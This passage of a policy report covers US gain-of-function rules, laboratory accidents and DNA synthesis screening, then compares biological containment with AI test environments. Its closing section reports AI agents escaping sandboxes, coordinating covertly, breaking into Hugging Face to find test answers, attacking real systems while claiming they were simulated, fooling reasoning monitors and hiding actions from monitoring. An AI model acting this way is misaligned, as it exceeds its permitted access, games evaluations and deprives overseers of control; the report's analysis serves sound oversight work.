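6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible
7. recreating something extinct or eradicated

An experiment counts as "dangerous gain-of-function research" if it both could have serious consequences for society and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. Such experiments lose federal funding. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

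Uncertain cases count as "potential" gain-of-function research. The lead researcher must decide in writing whether a project falls into either category. If it might, a committee at the institution helps assess the risks, and an independent federal body reviews the plan, usually within 90 days, and must be satisfied that the project is not the prohibited kind. If the work later seems to be prohibited, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

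Little separates the categories. "Potential" research needs only what experts would call a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the outcomes, and prohibited research a "substantial risk". A legal summary on Mondaq (2026) advises institutions to prepare a defensible way of telling them apart. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless. These audits matter because researchers make the first judgement themselves, and their grants depend on it.

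Purely computational work is not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Without such a link, a federally funded team may use software to design a new organism and come under the policy only when it plans to make one. This keeps control at the laboratory, which an inspector can visit, but a finished design can still be sent to a laboratory the policy does not cover. The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

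### The dispute over the 2026 policy

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported warnings that the limits would leave the country less ready for new outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions were broad, the penalties were high, and the scope of "potential" research was unclear. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

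Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who has criticised these experiments for years, quotes and rejects these objections. He points out that most of the seven categories appeared in the Fink report, a 2004 study by the US National Academies, so researchers have had two decades to get used to them. He sees no reason why the NIH would want to discourage research it funds, and he thinks the microbiologists brought the ban on themselves by defending their privileges instead of negotiating. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, has complained that scientific leaders for years presented the experiments as a way to prevent pandemics.

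Wain-Hobson's answer on the categories is incomplete. The Fink report proposed them as grounds for review, and the new policy uses similar ones as grounds for a ban, so vague wording can now do researchers much more harm. Changing which species a virus infects, for example, is routine when setting up animal tests of a vaccine. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of medical products, and the test of serious consequences should spare most routine work. Until the review body has decided some cases, though, cautious universities will probably avoid experiments that it would have allowed.

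Critics of the old system have a stronger case when they say its reviewers were too close to the research. Under the 2017 rules, a government funder decided which of its own projects to send for further review, and sent very few. The new body is separate from any one funder, which partly answers that complaint, but it still includes government officials, and agencies can ask for a faster review of work they call critical to national security.

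### Accidents in approved laboratories

Containment fails most often through small mistakes by trained people. In June 2014 a high-containment laboratory at the CDC sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less protected rooms, wrongly believing that it had killed the bacteria. Dozens of staff may have been exposed. The next month the agency disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with deadly H5N1 bird flu and sent it to a government poultry laboratory, where chickens died. Nobody fell ill in either case. The CDC helps to run the Select Agent Program and write the biosafety manual, so the cause was hardly a lack of guidance.

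In 2004, workers at a Beijing institute caught SARS from virus that colleagues had thought was dead. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one, the mother of a researcher.

The influenza of 1977 may have been a far larger accident. An H1N1 strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. Flu viruses change every year, but this strain was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so it had very probably been kept frozen. Nobody has identified the source, but the strain may have escaped from a laboratory or, as Wain-Hobson thinks possible, from a trial of a vaccine that was not weak enough.

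Licences and inspections make such mistakes rarer, but they come before a mistake and cannot undo it. In 2024 the CDC and the Department of Agriculture proposed tighter checks on level 3 laboratories and a requirement to report any discovered select agents (Federal Register (2024)). The reporting requirement would cover finds like the smallpox vials of 2014.

### Private money and other countries' laboratories

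The 2026 policy works through federal grants, so it has little power over anyone who does not seek one. A university that takes federal life-science money must also report privately funded work in the same categories each year, but it need not stop that work. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. According to the policy's first footnote, ending the research everywhere in the United States would take a new law.

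A ban in one country also cannot protect it from an accident in another, as the flu of 1977 suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention does not cover accidents in peaceful research. The policy calls on other governments to stop the research too, and forbids funding it in countries of concern. But ending that funding also ends the grant conditions, which were one of the few ways American officials could influence foreign laboratories.

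Funding never gave the NIH much influence over laboratories abroad. The agency helped pay for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, through an American charity. In 2021 it asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks but never received them, and it ended the funding the next year. Nobody has yet established whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

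## How orders for synthetic DNA are screened

Permits and inspections cover people who already hold a dangerous organism. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer of the State University of New York at Stony Brook showed that a laboratory could make one without ever having had a sample. They used the published genetic sequence of poliovirus and DNA from a commercial supplier to make live virus that paralysed or killed mice. Wimmer described the work as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

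Specialists were not very surprised. As Epstein and colleagues explain, scientists had known since the early 1980s that a DNA copy of poliovirus's genes could make cells produce the virus, but until 2002 they needed the virus itself to make the copy.

Most biologists buy their DNA instead of making it. They send a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and posts it back. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the main customers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms, and that American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide. A published sequence, like a published bomb design, can't be withdrawn, but the companies can still refuse to build the molecule.

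### Companies started without the government

Blue Heron, an American company founded in 1999, was one of the first to check its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested a program called Blackwatch, which compared each order with the genomes of select agents. The company ran the comparison against its own copy of the list, so it did not have to send customers' designs to an outside database.

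In 2004 George Church, a Harvard biologist, proposed a much broader system in which every supplier would screen every order, the government would license DNA-making machines and the chemicals they use, and a clearinghouse would look for related orders at different companies. Much of the later debate has been about the parts of this plan that nobody adopted.

Suppliers had their own reasons to screen orders. A December 2004 law made it a crime to make smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life. It defined the virus as anything with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious felony. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome and found that many companies checked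 their orders only sometimes or not at all. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to get sensible rules in place before something went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

In 2009 the industry split over whether a person had to look at suspicious orders. Two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fast, cheap and fully automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. A rival group led by German companies wanted an expert to examine every match. Critics said the automatic check would be weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers dropped it within about two months. In November five companies, including GeneArt and DNA2.0, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol requires an expert to review every match and then accept the order, investigate the customer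 further or refuse. Expert review has been part of American screening ever since and is now the expensive part.

### From advice to a condition of funding

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its first guidance on screening DNA orders in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and used a "best match" test, in which software compared an order with GenBank, the public database of known sequences, and flagged it only if the closest match was a regulated organism or toxin. Flagging everything similar to a regulated organism would have required many more experts. The guidance asked suppliers to catch any regulated stretch of 200 nucleotides or more, a threshold that officials agreed was arbitrary.

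Most suppliers complied. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, noted in a 2015 report that federal grantees made up a very large share of American customers, so the government could make screening nearly universal by requiring grantees to buy from suppliers that screen. A federal advisory board had recommended such a requirement in 2006.

DNA synthesis technology was advancing faster than the screening guidance. In 2018 Canadian virologists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which scientists had thought impossible for such a large virus. The US Department of Health and Human Services revised its guidance in 2023 to cover RNA as well as DNA, sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, and dangerous sequences from organisms that aren't on any official list. In 2024 the White House made buying from suppliers that screen orders a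 condition of federal research funding, but suppliers only had to declare that they complied.

The final version of that 2024 framework also narrowed what suppliers had to look for. It covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whereas earlier guidance covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. Many genes in a dangerous bacterium have ordinary functions such as digesting sugar, so the change spared suppliers many needless flags.

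The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the replacement, NSTM-6, did not come out until 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Meanwhile, the old framework's stricter standard, which included the 50-nucleotide stretches, was still due to start on 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Ram reported that month that the official guidance suppliers needed to apply it had not appeared.

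| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Nobody | Buyers with federal money | Buyers with federal life-science money |
| Shortest stretch checked | 200 nucleotides, double-stranded DNA only | 50 nucleotides | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who confirms that screening works | Nobody | Nobody | The supplier itself | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
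| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | 3 years, or 8 if possible | 3 years | 8 years |

### One order under the new policy

A university laboratory with a federal grant that wants a gene of 1,500 nucleotides has to buy it from a certified company, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier". The supplier first verifies the customer's identity. NIST, the federal agency that sets technical standards, will write the rules for this step. Under the IGSC's original protocol, suppliers ask for an institution, a shipping address and contact details, and check the customer's name against government lists.

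A screening program that NIST has verified must then compare the order with the sequences of concern. NIST will also maintain the list of these sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. Suppliers can use a free program instead of writing their own. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several, including the Common Mechanism, which a biosecurity nonprofit publishes, and SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab. SecureDNA encrypts both the order and the list before comparing them, which keeps customers' designs secret and prevents anyone from using the program to obtain the list.

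If nothing matches, the supplier makes and ships the gene. Otherwise, a person reviews the order. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill an order. Many flagged customers will have a good reason for their order, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need pieces of dangerous pathogens.

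The supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. NTI says the screening program's operator will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years. That minimum dates from the 2010 guidance, which based it on the time limit for prosecuting anyone who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful reason, so that the records exist for as long as prosecutors can bring a case.

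NIST will also test suppliers and screening programs by trying to get past them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), relaying a report in *Science*, says that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The requirements phase in over 340 days, so the last should apply from about 11 October 2027.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from fraud and lets insiders sue on its behalf. Universities will want to know where every tube of DNA came from. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped found SecureDNA, expects a lot of extra work for their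 biosafety officers.

The policy's weakest point may be NIST's budget. The policy gives NIST most of the technical work but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money is certain to arrive in the short time allowed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also asked NIST for specifications and methods of checking compliance, but NIST had not produced them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* records that NIST published a comparison of screening programs on a standard set of test sequences later that year, so the agency has some work to build on.

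### Why nearly every alarm is false

Malicious orders are presumably very rare, and this makes even an accurate screening program produce mostly false alarms. The numbers here are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which ten are malicious. The program flags 95% of the malicious orders and 1% of the honest ones. It then flags

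10 × 0.95 = 9.5 malicious orders

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 honest orders

The chance that a flagged order is malicious follows from Bayes' rule, where p is the share of orders that are malicious, s the share of those that the program flags, and f the share of honest orders that it flags:

P = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) ≈ 0.00095

That is about one in a thousand. The table shows what happens when one part of the system improves.

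| Invented case | Malicious orders flagged | Honest orders flagged | Flags for each malicious order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| Program catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Program catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 106 |
| First program, then a customer check that clears 99.9% of honest buyers and stops 90% of malicious ones | 8.6 | 10 | 2 |

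A more sensitive program barely changes the results. A tenfold cut in false flags helps a lot, but a good check on the customer helps far more, because the program can only recognise the sequence, while the person reviewing the order can find out whether the buyer has a plausible reason for wanting it. The last row is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the reviewer pays as much attention to the ten-thousandth honest customer as to the first, and that a malicious buyer has no convincing cover story. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have had a convincing one.

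If an expert in the example spends an hour on each flag and is paid $100, the false alarms cost $1 million, or about a dollar per order. That is a tiny share of the price of a long gene, but short strands sell for only a few dollars each. Suppliers told HHS in 2020 that screening was taking a growing share of the cost of short strands, because experts stayed expensive while DNA kept getting cheaper. Lowering the screening limit from 200 nucleotides to 50 improves security, but it adds a large number of cheap orders to be screened.

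NIST will have to decide which flags go to the FBI. If screening programs forward every flag, agents in the hypothetical example would receive 10,000 reports a year about ordinary researchers and nine or ten that matter.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

The owner of a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier who could refuse. A 2007 study by the Venter Institute, MIT and a Washington think tank listed three groups that a government could regulate: companies that sell DNA, owners of these machines, and people who use synthetic DNA. The 2023 guidance recommended that the machines identify sequences of concern before making them, according to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*. The 2024 framework covered sales of the machines to federally funded laboratories.

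Under NSTM-6, those laboratories may buy machines only from certified manufacturers. The machine must get permission from a verified screening program for each job, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This resembles the "black box" sale of centrifuges, but it also gives the manufacturer a permanent role in controlling the machine's use. Several commenters on the draft 2023 guidance pointed out that a manufacturer would then have to track each machine for its whole life, including after a resale.

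The rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warns that many older ones are in use and open to abuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require it. Church's 2004 plan would have had more effect on older machines because he also wanted to license the chemicals, and old machines need fresh chemicals too.

Before the new policy, the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that neither national nor international rules dealt adequately with benchtop synthesisers. Monrad and colleagues say that their plan for 2030 requires securing these machines, and that as far as they can tell nobody works on this full-time.

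### Buyers and sellers outside the policy

A company that takes no federal money can still buy DNA from whomever it likes. Under NSTM-6, agencies should apply the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it has no means of enforcing this. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may screen everyone because running two systems is awkward, and Esvelt hopes they will. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to screen orders.

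Gammack describes the present arrangement as an "honor system" in which careful companies delay some orders and turn down others, and may lose those sales to competitors that skip the checks. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) summarises a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian that calls this a collective action problem. Every supplier would benefit if nobody associated the industry with an attack, but each saves time and money by leaving the checking to the others. Free software removes only part of the burden, because most of it is expert time and slower delivery.

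DNA suppliers are asking Congress to regulate them, which companies seldom do. AEI reports, based on interviews, that many of them favour compulsory screening. Their reasons are partly self-interested, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and might use the rules to keep newcomers out. Mehta and Hopkins suggest open NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small companies can buy screening instead of building their own. That seems a sensible precaution. The risk to newcomers is not a good argument against rules, because the suppliers that check least currently have an advantage.

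Federal money influences suppliers outside the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that screening requirements for the American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. That reduction depends on foreign suppliers applying the same checks to customers in their own countries. The estimate also assumes a rule covering the whole American market, while NSTM-6 covers only the federally funded part.

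Suppliers in poorer countries face less of this pressure. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, found that many of them have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet addressed the issue. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It has no national screening policy, but BGI and other large Chinese suppliers belong to the IGSC.

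Monrad and colleagues accept that coverage will be incomplete and set three other goals for 2030. They want 90% of providers to spot sequences of concern in realistic tests, ordinary customers to get DNA cheaply and easily, and malicious buyers to be unsure enough about who screens that they cannot easily find a lax supplier. The last goal is hard to reconcile with NSTM-6, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and a list available to them is hard to keep from everyone else.

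### Dangerous sequences that look unfamiliar

Most screening programs check whether orders resemble known pathogens and toxins. This works well when the threat is already in the database. Gammack thinks it will work less well as AI helps biologists design sequences that are less obviously related to anything in nature. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, an October 2025 study in *Science* found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests, though the researchers did not show that the designs were dangerous and the software companies released fixes before publication.

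Regulators have responded by trying to define danger by what a sequence does, much as the new limits on virus research replaced a list of organisms with a list of outcomes. Ram describes the standard that fell due in October 2026 as a shift "from resemblance to function". This is the right approach, but it is hard to carry out. In 2010 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Biologists have learned a lot since then and know what many individual genes do, but a supplier still has little information for judging a new design with no close relative.

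Gronvall was already doubtful about lists in 2010. She welcomed that year's voluntary guidance but opposed stricter oversight, and thought an official database of dangerous sequences would be costly and too slow to keep up with biology. By 2021 she was testifying for an unsuccessful Maryland bill that would have made the state certify suppliers. She now regards screening as necessary but "one of many" tools. Her main objection is that NSTM-6 does not address the many ways biologists can alter DNA without ordering it made from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

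Esvelt is closer to the policy's supporters. He thinks it will make misuse harder, but he finds some of its key wording vague and considers the 50-nucleotide minimum too high to stop a determined attacker. Monrad and colleagues take a similar view of the older, longer limits. They say that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough alone, and that many current screening methods may need repairs now that AI systems can act as agents. They are funding work on shorter sequences and better algorithms. They also say they would make screening a lower priority if the technology outpaced it, which is notable because they are its main backers and wrote this the day after their biggest success.

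Sceptics have long made the opposite complaint, that screening guards against a threat few people could carry out. They argue that the real barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers learn by doing. This is a fair reason to doubt that cheap DNA alone would produce many attackers, but a weaker reason not to screen, because a refused order might stop the people who do have the skill.

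### Two bills and an open letter

Only Congress can bind private buyers nationwide. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. NIST would run a "sandbox" in which companies could test biosecurity tools, and officials would review the government's scattered powers over biology and plan how to fill the gaps. August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, have a narrower bill in the House, H.R. 10197.

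NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. Its preferred law would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whoever the customer is, and give Commerce a year to write binding rules. A law would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which any later president can revise. The present bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming at the next Congress. California is considering its own requirement, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack supports the aim but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around.

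The bills gained some unusual supporters on 3 June 2026, when the signatories of an open letter asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. They argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the signatories. Esvelt and heads of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

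As ChinaTalk points out, the burden of the control that the AI executives were asking for falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly at all on the companies that build models. Although a cynic could say that the executives prefer controls on someone else's industry, the suppliers signed too, and the case for screening was sound before AI companies took an interest in it.

### Britain and the European Union

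Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It covers suppliers, users and machine manufacturers. Under it, suppliers should have regular customers update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, and unlike the American government, the British government has not tied research funding to its guidance.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen its orders and check customers who want sequences of concern. The act would also cover benchtop machines. National authorities would audit suppliers, concentrating on the riskiest, and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Congress has not yet passed a similar law, so if the EU keeps to that timetable, private laboratories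 there may face stricter checks on their DNA orders than those in the United States.

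## What biological control implies for AI containment and access

Biosecurity officials focus mainly on the laboratories that work on dangerous organisms and the companies that sell the DNA to make them. An AI developer resembles the laboratory while it tests a new model on its own computers. Once it sells access to the model, it is more like the DNA company, because it can read customers' requests and refuse them.

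### Test environments as laboratories

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could carry out a cyberattack by asking it to break into practice targets. They do this in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have no route to real systems. They also switch off some of the public version's safeguards, since they can't measure the model's ability if it refuses to attack. Virologists have a similar problem, because they can't learn how a virus spreads from a dead sample.

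In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, escaped a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used flaws in the surrounding software to reach the internet and pass notes to each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to look for answers to the test they were taking.

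Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems. An outside partner had set up the tests and mistakenly left an internet connection open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything, although their instructions said they had no connection. Models at Meta and Google also reached real outside systems between July and September.

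| High-containment laboratory | Developer's test environment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed rooms, air that flows inwards | Sandbox with no internet access | Anthropic's partner left a connection open; OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws |
| Cabinets and suits as further layers | Monitoring that can stop a test | OpenAI's monitors did not cover these tests; Anthropic relied largely on the sandbox settings |
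| Immediate report of any release | No general federal duty | An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May and the tests went on |

### Stopping work and starting again

Both companies interrupted their work afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused cyber tests of unreleased models. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the paused training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei's later statement that the company had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

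OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted 11 days later, after teams of OpenAI's own agents had tried to escape and found further flaws for engineers to fix. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

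Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

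Unlike the biologists who jointly paused their work in 1974, each AI company in 2026 decided for itself what to stop, what counted as a repair and when to resume, while its competitors could carry on. Nobody outside OpenAI could judge whether its eleven-day pause was long enough.

### What a level, a report or a licence would have changed

A biosafety level would have helped most in Anthropic's case. Level 3 and 4 laboratories have several barriers, so leaving one door open should not let anything escape. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation, try to break it under supervision, and run a monitor that ends the test if the model leaves its permitted area. An inspector could verify each of these precautions, much as one can measure a laboratory's airflow.

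The benefit is less certain for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox before the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. A containment level that required monitoring might still have caught the agents. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it estimates that its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because engineers improved the system after studying this incident.

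A duty to report could have worked even earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not grasp the significance. A laboratory that holds select agents must report any release immediately, even if nobody falls ill. The equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a model gets out of a closed environment, whatever it does next. California's SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

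News of one company's accident can also prompt others to look for their own. A letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office notes that Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, and that the earliest incident Anthropic had then admitted dated from April. If OpenAI had reported in May to a body that warned other developers, Anthropic might have started looking two months sooner. But a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic's first search missed one from January that its later assessment includes.

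Someone independent also needs to follow up on reports. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the July attack, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excludes the warnings in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, since it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. In both cases, though, the company under investigation set the terms.

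A licence would go further, because a regulator could inspect a test environment before work began and close it afterwards. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar that would require government authorisation to develop certain advanced models and let officials order a dangerous system off the internet. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, so it goes much further than a laboratory permit. Licences do not prevent every accident, since the CDC laboratories that had accidents in 2014 had every approval. A licence for the developer alone would also not have covered the contractor whose mistake started Anthropic's incidents.

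OpenAI and Anthropic prefer lighter controls. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI wants common severity levels and reporting thresholds but says these should not automatically lead to licensing. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would need a judge to block a model, and could do so only if it could foresee the model soon causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The law firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has done harm on that scale. A threshold that high suits an order to withdraw a product, but it would be far too late for a laboratory, where containment rules exist to deal with small escapes.

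The main federal measure for now is a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that another pioneer, Yann LeCun, did not sign and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. He may well be right about the cause, and one signatory, Toby Walsh, told Australian radio that basic isolation would have prevented some of them, according to the news site Arab48. But most laboratory accidents are engineering or handling failures too, which is why biosafety rules exist.

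### Where the laboratory comparison fails

Biologists can assign an organism to a biosafety level because they agree on what makes it dangerous. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* lists the criteria in the American manual: how easily the organism infects, how severe the disease is, how it spreads, where it came from and what the laboratory plans to do with it. AI has no agreed equivalent. Anthropic named its "AI Safety Levels" after the biosafety levels in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have scales, but each company writes its own scale and grades its own models.

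*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies and give federal agencies six months to publish a common scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That deadline is ambitious, since biologists took eight years to get from the first NIH guidelines to a biosafety manual. A rough scale might still be better than none, because the biologists who wrote the manual also had to classify organisms they knew little about, and they told laboratories to err on the side of caution.

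A more fundamental difference is that AI agents, unlike germs, can search for ways out of containment. OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses, shared what they found and divided the work. A containment suit that stops Ebola today will stop it in ten years, but a sandbox that holds one model may not hold the next, so developers have to assess the sandbox against the particular model inside it. OpenAI now uses its own agents to attack its defences for this reason. The method is sensible, but a failed attack shows only that those agents found no further way out.

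A model's behaviour also depends on what testers tell it. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It then attacked real systems, writing repeatedly that they were simulated. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also ran new monitors over the records, and those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the episode because they treated its claim that nothing was real as true. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this kind of behaviour. The company now advises testers to write "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access".

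Scale adds to the risk, because developers run each test thousands of times. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If each run has the same chance p of an incident, the chance of at least one in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 10,000 runs this comes to 35%. The figure is crude because four of the six runs were the same test aimed at the same company, but it shows why a failure that is rare in any one run can still have a substantial chance of occurring over many runs.

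In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen writes that virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies with containment failures lecture them about pandemics. Her contrast is fair for a university that holds listed viruses, but weaker for a private company working with unlisted ones, where few federal rules apply.

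### The AI company as a supplier

DNA suppliers check who is ordering and what they have ordered, and AI companies do the same. Their classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scan requests and answers and block the prohibited ones. Customers who want more than the ordinary service have to identify themselves and show a good reason. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 with cyber safeguards, while a restricted group of partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without them. Google DeepMind will offer Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab "trusted access" to its leading models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

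GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends trusted access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to make up for the weaker restrictions. The oversight matters because approval covers more than it does in the DNA trade. A DNA supplier checks each order for the particular customer and gene, while an AI customer with trusted access can ask for anything within the relaxed area. Another GovAI paper, *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, suggests making biosafety certification a condition of access to high-risk models, which would at least show that the customer has a proper laboratory.

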